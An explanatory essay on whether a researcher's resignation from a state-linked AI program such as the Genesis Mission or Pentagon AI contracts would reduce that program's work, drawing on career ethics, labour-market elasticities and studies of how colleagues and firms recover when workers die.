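# Replaceability and the effect of leaving a national AI program

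## What does it mean to say that leaving makes no difference?

Replaceability is the degree to which a post's results would stay the same if the next available person held it. The idea comes from the ethics of careers, where it helps distinguish the work a person does from the difference that person makes. A researcher who considers quitting a government AI program because it seems dangerous will often hear that quitting is pointless, since someone else will take the post, do the same work and worry about it less. This is a no-difference argument, which holds that an act is permissible, or that refusing it is pointless, because the result would come about anyway. Research on hiring can examine whether a replacement would do the same work, but it cannot settle the ethical question of whether that would justify staying.

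Much of the debate is about private companies, especially the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models. States are a different kind of employer, and the AI work they hire people to do is less obvious than the phrase "national program" suggests.

### National AI programs in December 2026

A national AI program is AI development that a state runs, directs or contracts for in order to gain or keep a lead over rival states. A government laboratory can qualify, and so can a company's contract to build military AI tools. A tax office's purchase of a chatbot does not, because it isn't meant to help the state get ahead of another country.

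People often compare national AI programs with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy also misleads someone deciding whether to leave, because the public record shows no single state-run AI project on that scale in the United States or China. One could exist in secret, as the Manhattan Project did.

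The nearest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads under a 2025 executive order. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. Some 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and industry has added $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar help. The Manhattan Project had cost $2 billion by 1945, according to HeadTopics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump*, or well over $30 billion in today's money. Genesis is also short of money. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and in late November, as FedScoop reported,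 Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for the mission.

The two projects differ in kind as well as in size. Genesis spreads its work over many teams, with 297 projects in the first year's cohort (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). A good deal of the effort goes into cleaning up old datasets and upgrading scientific instruments. A physicist who makes laboratory records machine-readable is taking part in a national AI program, but her work is far from building a more powerful general model, so the case for her leaving is weaker.

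Defense contracts are closer to what worries most doubters. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of tools that the military now uses on its classified networks. Because the contractors are frontier labs, much of what researchers have learned about working at a lab applies directly.

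Washington has added two looser arrangements since September. Both have "Super Intelligence" in their names because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The two terms mean the same thing in law for now, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations and a board-level committee. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that none of this creates an enforceable federal requirement. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force of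 officials meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. Neither arrangement turns the labs into state laboratories. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still demanding that step on October 30, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reported Anthropic's stock-market listing, which would be surprising for a company about to be nationalized.

In China the state sets goals and companies do much of the building. A 2017 State Council plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and well-known Chinese models come from firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far officials direct research inside those firms, so there is less evidence for any claim about what one departure would change there than for the same claim about an American contractor. IANS reports that the Chinese and American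 governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but the agreement does not merge or end either side's efforts.

Many people inside a national AI program never applied to join one. An engineer Google hired in 2023, for example, may have found herself in one in 2025, when the company signed a contract. For her, "leaving" could mean resigning or moving to another team, and the questions about who would take over her work apply to both.

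### What a person does and what a person adds

The standard example comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A graduate called Sophie could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world, where she would save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps a slightly less efficient doctor who would save nine.

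Sophie's direct impact, the visible result of her work in the post, is ten lives saved a week. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise, which is one life a week. She is highly replaceable because nine of the ten lives would have been saved without her. Patients would give no less credit to her replacement, the person who does the work if she does not, but only the one additional life matters to Sophie's decision.

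The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), defines replaceability the other way round, as the degree to which a role's impact "would vary" if the next most likely candidate filled it. Taken literally, that would make Sophie more replaceable the worse her replacement was. But the same page gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, most of which someone else would have performed anyway. That example fits the ordinary sense, in which a person is replaceable if their absence changes little.

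The figure of nine lives depends on the job market. MacAskill reasons that a charity with good selection methods picks the best candidate first, so the runner-up will be somewhat worse, but the gap will be small if there are many strong applicants. The gap is larger when there are few. He adds in a footnote that the facts about replacement can be considerably more complicated than his example. They are, because Sophie's replacement may leave another useful post empty, and Sophie will do something else with her time. A full comparison would include everything that follows from each choice, whereas the figures of ten and nine cover only one job.

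The same subtraction works when the job does harm. MacAskill's example is an engineering job at a petrochemical company. If Sophie takes the job, the harm she adds is only the carbon dioxide her work helps to release beyond what her replacement's would have. She cares about the climate and the typical applicant may not, so the difference could even be negative. Machine-learning researchers who have doubts about working on a defense contract hear nearly the same argument.

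### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case against leaving looks like this:

1. The employer will refill the post.
2. The replacement will do the work about as well.
3. The replacement will be less scrupulous than the person who left.
4. Only the difference in outcome matters.

Suppose a post contributes ten units of harm a year. If someone leaves it and the employer hires a replacement who is equally good at the job, the post still contributes ten units a year. The claim that leaving makes no difference assumes only that the employer refills the post and that the replacement is equally able. It concerns whether leaving changes the amount of harm, and a person might have other reasons to leave.

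If the replacement also has fewer scruples, and the post then contributes twelve units, leaving makes things worse by two. This is a much stronger conclusion because it gives the doubter a reason to stay, while the weaker one only removed a reason to leave. People who make the argument easily switch between the two conclusions, and a reply that refutes the stronger one may not refute the weaker one.

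One recent case bears on the assumption that someone will refill the post, though it involves a whole company rather than one worker. Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep its models out of certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and with fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", labeled the company a supply chain risk, and moved its classified work to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, as saying that about 90 percent of the move was complete by September. Michael had good reason to make the switch sound easy, and the dispute was then still before the courts, but the Pentagon did find substitutes within months. However, it was replacing a finished product with several competitors on the market, which is different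 from replacing one of the people who build such products. Economists also treat replacement as a matter of degree, in which one worker's withdrawal shrinks a field by some fraction of a job.

The claim about scruples holds only if scruples change how someone does the work. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Schindler's presence mattered because he did the job differently. A doubter who stays and does exactly what an enthusiast would have done has no counterfactual impact, even if the doubts are sincere.

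This also puts the two claims about the replacement in tension. If the replacement does the work equally well in every respect that counts, their weaker scruples make no difference. Someone who wants to hold both claims has to say which part of the work stays the same and which part gets worse. For example, the new model might still finish training on schedule, but nobody objects any more when a manager skips a safety test. That account is coherent but fairly specific, and it requires that objections of this kind have some effect in the program concerned.

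The last premise, that only the outcome counts, is a moral claim that labor data cannot establish. Even if hiring records showed that every vacancy is filled within a week by someone just as able, a researcher who thinks it wrong to help build a dangerous system could consistently resign. The classic case supporting her is Bernard Williams's chemist George, who hears that a keener man will take a chemical weapons job if he declines it. MacAskill, whose paper supplies much of the reasoning above, does not go as far as this premise. He calls making a difference "one important moral consideration" and accepts that there are strong reasons apart from consequences against becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

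### Leaving is not the same as declining to join

MacAskill's Sophie is choosing a career, and neither she nor her rival for the job works at the charity yet. A researcher in a national AI program already has her job, so the subtraction gives a different result for her.

The most direct difference between leaving a job and declining one is the knowledge the employer loses. When an applicant declines, the replacement is another newcomer, and either person would need months to learn the codebase, the hardware and why earlier experiments failed. When an insider leaves, the employer replaces a trained person with an untrained one. The replacement may eventually be as good, but the program loses something in the meantime, and on classified work a new hire may also have to wait for a security clearance. So the premise that the replacement will do the work about as well is less plausible for leavers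 than for applicants, at least for a while. But if the leaver takes that knowledge to another contractor on the same program, the state may lose very little.

An insider's colleagues also notice when she leaves. They may ask why, and a few may leave too, whereas hardly anyone notices when an outsider decides not to apply. But she could also influence those colleagues by staying, because she attends meetings and design reviews that are closed to outsiders. She loses most of that influence when she leaves, while someone who doesn't apply gives up only the chance to gain it.

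Standing works in a similar way. A legislator or a journalist has more reason to listen to someone who worked on a system than to someone who turned down an interview, and the insider can tell them which tests the team ran and which warnings managers ignored. But in a state program, unlike an ordinary company, secrecy law can make it a crime to disclose the facts that would make a departure persuasive, so someone who leaves classified work may have standing but be unable to use it in public. Her knowledge also becomes outdated once her access ends.

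An insider also has evidence that an applicant lacks. MacAskill considers the objection that people who enter a morally doubtful career to do good may burn out or slowly take on the views of those around them. An applicant can only guess whether that would happen to her, but an insider can check whether she has ever refused a task or reported a problem, and whether anything changed when she did. If she has never changed anything this way, the claim that her scruples hold the program back is doubtful, whoever would replace her.

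The code she wrote and the people she trained remain with the program, so leaving can remove only her future contribution, whereas the applicant who declines has not yet contributed anything.

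## When one researcher leaves, how much less work gets done?

A field can lose work when someone leaves even if the employer refills the post. If the replacement comes from another team in the same field, that team is now a person short, and if the employer had to offer more money to get her, it may have to go without its next hire. Economists trace these effects through the whole job market and estimate the average loss from one departure, which is usually a fraction of a job.

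In 2014, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, published Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* O'Keeffe-O'Donovan asked how many extra jobs of a given kind are created, on average, when one more person becomes available to do them. The same reasoning applies in reverse when someone leaves.

### From one departure to a fraction of a job

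Suppose a field has 10,000 AI researchers, all about equally good, who work for many employers at a going wage. If one leaves the field, employers still want 10,000 people at the old wage but can find only 9,999, so an employer with a vacancy offers slightly more to fill it. As the wage rises, some employers cut their least valuable post because it is no longer worth the money, and some people outside the field enter because it now pays enough. The wage stops rising once the cuts and the new arrivals add up to one, which closes the gap the researcher left.

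How the gap divides between cuts and arrivals depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity of labor supplied or demanded changes when the wage changes by one percent. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand (as a positive number, although employers want fewer people when the wage rises) and e_s the elasticity of supply. If L people work in the field and the wage rises by a fraction x, employers cut e_d × L × x posts and e_s × L × x outsiders enter. The two have to sum to one:

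(e_d × L × x) + (e_s × L × x) = 1

Solving for the wage rise gives x = 1 / (L × (e_s + e_d)). Multiplying this by e_d × L gives the number of posts that employers cut, and L cancels:

net job effect = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

The net job effect is the expected number of jobs, between 0 and 1, that disappear from a field when one worker withdraws from it. It varies a good deal with the elasticities:

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Wage rise in a field of 10,000 | Outsiders who enter | Jobs that disappear |
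|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.004% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.004% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the top row, outsiders respond strongly to pay and employers weakly, so newcomers fill four-fifths of the gap. In the bottom row, few outsiders can or will enter the field, and employers mostly adjust by employing fewer people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the same range of 0.2 to 0.8 for textbook job markets in a comment under Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. He cited no measurements, so the range is better treated as a guess about what is typical.

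The wage changes in the table are tiny. On a salary of $300,000, a rise of 0.005 percent is $15 a year, and it's hard to believe that any laboratory would cancel a post over that. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's answer is that the result is an expectation. In the 80,000 Hours example, one new worker pushes an hourly wage from $15.01 down to $15.00. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody just misses a job at the higher wage and gets one at the lower. The expected number of new jobs is then 0.5, although the actual number is either one or zero. A bigger field doesn't make the effect smaller either. Among a million researchers, the wage would move a hundredth as far, but a hundred times as many people could react to the change.

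Real employers also ignore small changes, since reviewing a hiring plan takes time and money. But after ignoring several in a row, an employer is closer to having to review the plan, and one more departure may trigger the review. If 1,000 departures would remove 500 jobs, each removes half a job on average, even when the cuts come in a few large batches. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, discuss a similar dispute over whether one shopper who stops buying meat changes how many animals farmers raise.

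An average of this kind is the right figure for a researcher who doesn't know whether her own departure would trigger anything. But an insider may know. For example, if her manager has announced that the agency will freeze every post that falls vacant before the end of the fiscal year, she should use that information instead of the average.

### What sets the elasticities

Supply is elastic when people can easily move in from neighboring fields. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan puts banking and consulting in this group, because their workers can easily go elsewhere and be replaced, and expects a net job effect below 0.5. The effect is probably above 0.5 for charity jobs, since people who badly want to work for a charity don't join or leave over small changes in pay. Qualified doctors may be near the middle. Demand for them is inelastic because hospitals can't easily use anyone else in their place, and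 supply is inelastic because people who have gone through medical school rarely do anything else.

These are informed guesses, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan admits that research offers little help with any single industry. To measure how employers respond to wages, an economist needs an event that changes the supply of workers and nothing else, and such events are rare. The existing estimates can differ widely. One study of nurses found that the elasticity of supply to an individual hospital was between 1.3 and 3.8, while a later one found 0.1. If the hospital's elasticity of demand were 0.5, the net job effect would be between 0.12 and 0.28 on the earlier estimates and 0.83 on the later one. Since the estimates for nurses vary this much, a precise figure for AI researchers would not be justified.

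Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data on wages and concluded that the supply of scientific labor is "quite inelastic". When the government spent more on research, a significant share of the money went into higher pay, particularly for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in fields tied to defense. Inelastic supply raises the net job effect, so this is some evidence that leaving matters. However, the study predates modern AI and covers scientists in general. Demand is probably inelastic too in a field that depends on expertise, because an employer can't replace its experts with equipment. That would at least partly offset the effect of inelastic supply, since two elasticities of 0.5 give the same net job effect as two elasticities of 1.

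For the same reason, we can't infer the net job effect from the scarcity of AI talent alone. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) describes an acute shortage, with large wage premiums for AI skills. High pay is a sign that employers want more people than they can easily find, but the net job effect depends on how many outsiders would enter, and how many posts employers would cut, if pay rose by another one percent.

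### Fixed headcounts and threshold hiring

With a fixed headcount, the elasticity of demand and the net job effect are both zero. The number of British training places for doctors and barristers hardly changes from year to year, and there are more qualified applicants than places, so if one trainee drops out before the course starts, the next on the list gets in. Much the same happens where a union or a minimum wage keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job can find one, because someone is always waiting to fill a vacancy. Most people who say that leaving is pointless seem to picture the job market this way.

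Ben Kuhn, who writes from experience in software and finance, describes the opposite case. Some employers practice threshold hiring, taking everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's example is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says expands as fast as it can find people able to do the work. If a qualified person stays away from such a firm, nobody replaces them and the net job effect is close to 1, because anyone else who was good enough already had an offer.

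An economist might object that a firm in this position should pay more until it has all the people it wants. Kuhn gives three replies. Technical talent may be so scarce that even a large raise would bring in nobody new. Firms with high profit margins can also hire a little irrationally without quickly losing out to competitors. And even if threshold hiring is a mistake, a person choosing a job should go by how firms actually hire.

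Paul Christiano, who later became known for his research on AI safety, replied in a comment under the essay that a firm's hiring threshold depends on how crowded the whole industry is. A firm that wants to make money hires anyone who will bring in more than they cost. As people enter finance, each additional trader finds fewer good trades, so firms raise their standards, and they lower them again when people leave. From inside any one firm this looks like threshold hiring, with no quota and an offer for everybody who is good enough. But after a departure, some of the people who just missed the threshold last year get in this year, which offsets part of the loss. Christiano therefore expected the true effect to be much closer to the supply-and-demand answer than to 1.

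Kuhn also thought that hiring decisions were so opaque that in most cases nobody could work out whether replacement happens. Christiano agreed that they were opaque but saw no reason why that should favor the conclusion that one departure means one fewer worker. He argued that the elasticities are still the best place to start when you know very little about an employer.

Christiano's view is stronger over several years, but Kuhn may be right about the first year. Suppose a laboratory hires every applicant who scores 80 on a programming test. A month after a resignation, it still won't hire someone who scored 79. If resignations have put its projects behind schedule a year later, its managers have a good reason to accept a 78. So a researcher who is worried about a system that her program will finish next spring should assume a net job effect near 1 if her employer really hires by threshold.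 Someone worried about the next decade should assume less. Kuhn's claim about the shortage of talent also survives part of Christiano's objection, because if hardly anyone is left to hire even at a lower standard, lowering it won't bring in many people.

### When the replacement is less able

So far we have assumed that all researchers are equally good. But when a laboratory lowers its standard to fill a gap, it hires someone it would have rejected before. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan left out such differences to keep the model simple, but they are easy to add.

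Suppose the leaver produces q units of work, a replacement produces r, and the net job effect is s. The field loses q for certain. With a probability of 1 − s a replacement makes up r of it, so on average the field gets back (1 − s) × r:

expected loss of work = q − (1 − s)r

Suppose the researcher who leaves produces 1 unit of work and a replacement would produce 0.8. If the net job effect is 0.5, the field gets back 0.4 units on average and loses 0.6. If the headcount is fixed, the field is certain to get back 0.8 and loses 0.2. Under strict threshold hiring, it loses the whole unit.

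In MacAskill's example, a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the runner-up for her job would save nine. This is the case where s is zero, because the charity is certain to hire the runner-up. If the chance of hiring the runner-up were only even, her contribution would be 5.5 lives a week instead of one. Whether there is a runner-up at all matters more here than how good the runner-up is, although MacAskill's example draws attention to the runner-up's quality.

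The formula can also give a negative number, which means the resignation speeds the program up. This can happen when the headcount is fixed and the researcher has lost faith in her program. She may be working at half speed, and an eager newcomer will get more done. It is much less likely where jobs disappear. With a net job effect of 0.5, the replacement would have to be twice as productive as the leaver to keep total output the same.

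How far r falls short of q depends on how unusual the leaver is. Todd's *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) notes that employers often find the top candidate a much better fit than the next one. *Economics of superstar AI researchers*, from the research organization Epoch AI, argues that a researcher who is only twice as good as the typical one could be worth many times the salary, because even a small improvement to a product with a billion users is very valuable. She may also be able to do something that several typical researchers together can't. A classified military system doesn't have a billion users, but Epoch AI adds that in a race even a slightly better chance of winning can be worth a lot, and a government trying to stay ahead of a rival would probably agree. If such a researcher produces 2 units of work and her replacement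 produces 1, output falls by one unit even if the employer fills her post the same day.

### The chain of replacements

The person who fills a vacancy has usually left another job to do it. Todd (2012) called this the Iteration Effect in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* His Simple Analysis compares a worker only with the person who would replace her. His Sophisticated Analysis also counts the consequences of that person leaving their old job, of someone else leaving a job to fill it, and so on.

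For example, a researcher quits a defense contractor, which hires an engineer away from a company that builds medical software. The medical company replaces him with a university lecturer, and the university leaves her post empty. If each newcomer does 80 percent of what the previous person did, the contractor and the medical company each lose 0.2 units of work, and the university loses a whole unit. The departure has removed a full post from AI research, but from the university rather than from the defense work the researcher objected to. Universities are a likely place for such a chain to end because, as the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* points out, industry can make top faculty offers that universities cannot match.

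The net job effect therefore depends on how widely one draws the field. A single employer in a competitive market can fill almost any vacancy at the going rate, so its labor supply is extremely elastic and the net job effect is near zero. The effect is larger for AI research in the whole country, because replacements have to come from outside AI. Someone afraid of what one national program will build should estimate the effect on that program, while someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast everywhere should look at all capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. A researcher who leaves a Pentagon project for a frontier lab's core model team has not withdrawn from capabilities work at all.

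Her next job also starts its own chain of job changes. If she joins a safety organization with a fixed number of posts, she displaces another applicant, who then takes some other job. If the organization was struggling to find anyone qualified, she adds almost one full person's work.

Todd also argued that such consequences usually determine which career is ethically better. This is a much stronger claim than the claim that the chain exists, and it is hard to apply because almost nobody can say who will fill the third job in the chain.

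### What changes when the employer is a state

American security clearances normally go only to citizens, so many AI researchers who work in the United States couldn't take a classified post at any salary. Others are eligible but would have to wait for clearance. These rules make the supply of researchers inelastic because higher pay can't make someone a citizen or complete a background check. A small pool of workers isn't necessarily inelastic, since a one percent raise could still enlarge it by one or two percent. If the elasticity of demand is 1 and clearance rules cut the elasticity of supply from 2 to 0.5, the net job effect doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

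This applies only to people who need a clearance. Much of the work behind a military AI tool goes into the general model underneath it, which a frontier lab can train with its ordinary staff. The Google engineer who became part of a national program through a contract may never have handled classified information. If she leaves, Google can hire a replacement from anywhere it normally recruits.

The effect also depends on whether the state fixes the number of posts or the amount of money. An agency with 40 approved research posts and plenty of good applicants will have 40 researchers next year whoever resigns. If a program instead has a fixed payroll, it can afford about one percent fewer people when wages rise by one percent. Its elasticity of demand is therefore 1, and the net job effect is 1 / (1 + e_s), or 0.67 if the elasticity of supply (e_s) is 0.5 and 0.33 if it is 2. The Genesis Mission,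 with its unsettled budget, looks more like the second kind. The frontier labs that hold defense contracts have plenty of their own money, so a cap on the contract doesn't limit their hiring in the same way.

A government that thinks it is in a race may not accept a smaller program. If it insists on 500 researchers whatever they cost, the elasticity of demand is zero again, and each resignation pushes up pay a little and draws someone in from elsewhere. Goolsbee found signs that federal research money raised the pay of scientists even at firms that received none of it, which made private research more expensive and crowded some of it out. A departure from such a program might therefore slow AI work in the country without slowing the program.

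Rigid civil-service pay scales can push the net job effect close to 0 or close to 1. The derivation above relies on a rising wage to bring in outsiders, and an agency with a rigid scale can't offer one. If people are queuing for the job anyway, perhaps for its security or out of patriotism, the next person in line fills the opening and the effect is near 0. If the scale is so far below what companies pay that the agency already has lasting vacancies, a resignation adds another and the effect is near 1. An insider can often tell which case applies by finding out how long her agency's last few openings took to fill.

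But agencies can get around their own pay scales by giving the work to a contractor that pays market rates or by moving someone over from another department. The federal government has employed about 200,000 scientists in recent years, just under half of them in research and development, according to Bruce and de Figueiredo's chapter on innovation inside the US government. Few of these scientists could lead the training of a large AI model, but a transfer is realistic for work such as preparing scientific data. The transfer then leaves a gap in another federal laboratory.

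### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes many employers, but for some skills the state is the only one. Few organizations other than a nuclear-armed government need someone to evaluate AI tools for weapons design. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suggests that with a single employer the net job effect would be slightly larger than in a competitive market, because the cost of one more worker rises faster than the wage. But a case with linear supply and demand shows that this isn't always true.

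Suppose the wage needed to attract staff rises by b with each additional worker, while the value of an additional worker to the employer falls by d. In a competitive market, one departure removes b / (b + d) jobs, which is the earlier formula with slopes in place of elasticities. A sole employer has to give every raise to its whole staff, so its cost of an additional worker rises by 2b with each hire. But one departure raises that cost by only b, so employment falls by b / (2b + d). If b and d are equal, the loss is a third of a job instead of half. So a state being the only employer in a specialty is no reason to think that leaving it removes more work, unless its pay is stuck too low to fill its posts.

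The loss of work can also differ from the loss of jobs. *Replaceability (2012)* gives the example of a surgeon who retires at 47 instead of 70. Her colleagues work somewhat more to keep the operating room staffed while the hospital looks for a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so patients she would have saved. A research team can also cover for a missing colleague for a few months, until people are tired or start to leave. An employer might also cut the post and spend the salary on computing power or AI coding tools. In that case the net job effect is high, but the loss of work may be small, and the formula for lost work would overestimate it.

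The formula's errors are largest for very small groups of specialists. An elasticity describes the average response of many people, so it doesn't fit a case where only six people in the country can diagnose why a training run across tens of thousands of chips keeps failing, and the outcome depends on whether any of the other five is willing to move. The formula also adds up each person's work as if colleagues didn't depend on one another. If five engineers can't make progress for two months because the one person who understood the system has left, the program loses ten months of their work as well as hers. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought such cases were rare in junior jobs and more common as people gain specialized skills. A senior researcher thinking of leaving would learn more by listing the people who could take over her work, and asking herself whether any of them would accept the job, than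 by looking for the right elasticity.

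## How hard are AI researchers to replace?

Comparing a research team's output before and after a resignation is a poor way to measure how much the person mattered. People often quit projects that are already going badly, so a fall in output may have caused the departure rather than resulted from it. A considerate researcher may also wait until the system works before leaving. Economists avoid these problems by studying losses that had nothing to do with the person's work, usually deaths.

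The main studies cover American biologists and inventors, scientists in Nazi Germany and the staff of small German firms, so applying them to AI takes some care. They also measure effects at different levels. A death can set back the deceased's closest collaborators for years while the employer fills the post and the wider field carries on. Someone who doubts a national AI program mostly wants to know how leaving would affect the program. None of these studies measures anything quite like a national program, which is bigger than a team and smaller than a field.

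### What the closest colleagues lose

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5 percent of the profession. They selected the 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research, leaving out deaths that followed a long illness because colleagues can prepare for those. They then compared nearly all of the 5,267 medical-school researchers who had written papers with one of the 112 to similar scientists whose eminent coauthor had lived.

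After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent, counting papers in widely cited journals more heavily, and it never recovered. The drop became statistically significant only after three or four years. That may be because coauthors take time to use up the star's last ideas, and because the typical research grant lasts three to five years.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. Most of them weren't working with the star when the star died, and their last joint paper was, on average, about nine years old. Close collaborators did only slightly worse than casual ones, and they seem to have found new partners for some of the work. The losses were larger for people whose research was close in subject to the star's. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency did no worse than the rest, which suggests that the losses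 didn't come from losing help with grants.

The average star had 47 coauthors. If each of them produces 5 percent less, the total loss is more than two people's work, on top of the star's own. The formula for lost work in the previous section leaves this loss out, so its estimate could be much too low for an eminent AI researcher. But most people who consider leaving a national AI program are not that eminent.

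Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary people. They linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, and followed the coinventors of both. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' coinventors were earning about $7,000 (4 percent) a year less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15 percent.

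These losses were mostly limited to people who had invented things with the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues also looked at coworkers who had never done so, and at inventors who had worked only with the deceased's collaborators, and ruled out disruption of the firm as the main explanation. The loss was larger for collaborators who had worked with the deceased a lot, and most of it consisted of inventions the two would have made together. The evidence also suggested that partners get better at working together over several projects, rather than being a good or bad match from the start.

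A new hire can learn the codebase in a few months but will still lack the years of shared practice. An employer may be slow to notice the difference. After a collaborator's death, the survivors' patents and pay declined gradually, partly because they were still benefiting from earlier joint work. Similarly, a team may keep releasing results from experiments designed by a researcher who has just left.

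When a researcher leaves, the effect on the rest of the laboratory is probably small. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, along with others it considered politically unreliable. In *Peer effects in science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger followed the country's university physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that scientists became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. But Jaravel and colleagues cite a related result of Waldinger's, that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry.

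A resignation from an AI program would probably follow the same pattern and mostly hurt the few people who did joint work with the person who left. But it is less clear who counts as a coauthor when hundreds of people contribute to one model. The engineer who keeps the training run going affects all of them, but most hardly know her, and a competent successor might restore that part of her contribution fairly quickly. Her collaboration with the two colleagues who designed experiments with her every week is harder to rebuild.

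### How employers recover

The best evidence on whether employers fill the jobs of workers they lose comes from ordinary firms. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (*How Substitutable Are Workers?*, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in firms with fewer than 30 employees. They excluded workers who had been in the hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where no worker died that year.

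After a worker died, the average firm was short by 0.34 of a worker in the first year and 0.12 in the second, which adds up to nearly half a year of one person's work. From the third year on, there was no detectable difference in headcount. So the employer does refill the post, as the supply-and-demand model predicts for a single small firm, but not immediately.

Refilling the job is also expensive. The firms raised the pay of the remaining staff by about 0.7 percent in the first year, with larger raises for people in the same occupation as the deceased. Jäger and colleagues reasoned that a firm wouldn't pay its existing workers more if it could easily hire new ones. From the size of the raises and the pace of hiring, they estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of that worker's annual salary. Surveys of firms' recruiting and training costs usually suggest about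 one month's pay. The new estimates depend on an economic model, but they include costs that such surveys miss, such as the raises and the loss of an experienced person.

On a salary of $300,000, that range would be $195,000 to $834,000. A frontier lab could pay this without changing its plans. A government agency with a fixed budget might have to leave another post empty for a year or two, so the departure would harm the program more than the loss of one person would.

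Specialists were harder to replace. The estimated costs were higher where few people in the local job market did the same kind of work. When a manager or a worker in a highly skilled or specialized job died, colleagues in other occupations earned less afterwards, presumably because their work was worth less without that person. Something similar could happen in an AI program that lost the person who plans its training runs, since the engineers who maintain the chips would have less useful work to do.

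A researcher who resigns in protest might have left later anyway. The study matched each worker who died with a similar worker at another firm. About 13 percent of these matched workers had left their firm after one year, and about 43 percent after five years, for ordinary reasons. If the researcher would have left two years later, for a better salary or because her partner found a job in another city, her resignation removes at most two years of her own work, however hard she is to replace.

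The German records have relevant gaps, as they exclude civil servants and don't show how far a salary exceeds a ceiling, which was €66,000 in West Germany in 2011. The firms were also very small. A firm of 15 loses 7 percent of its staff when one person leaves, whereas a large lab can usually move somebody from another team the same week.

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared a much larger shock, the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany, with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings and equipment. When departments lost 10 percent of their human capital, their output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. A 10 percent loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered.

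This suggests that research organizations recover more easily from losing equipment than from losing people, but there are two reasons to be careful about applying it to one resignation from an AI program. The Nazi government dismissed scientists from many universities at once, which left departments with fewer candidates to fill their vacancies, whereas one resignation barely shrinks the pool. Computing hardware also matters far more in AI than most equipment did in a 1930s chemistry department.

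The importance of hardware may make individual AI researchers easier to do without. Researchers in a large lab usually have more ideas than they have chips to test them on. When one leaves, her share of the computing power goes to the next experiment in the queue. The program loses the difference in value between her experiment and the next best one, which could be small if her colleagues have plenty of good ideas. It would be large if she was the one who could tell which experiments were worth running.

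### How fields recover

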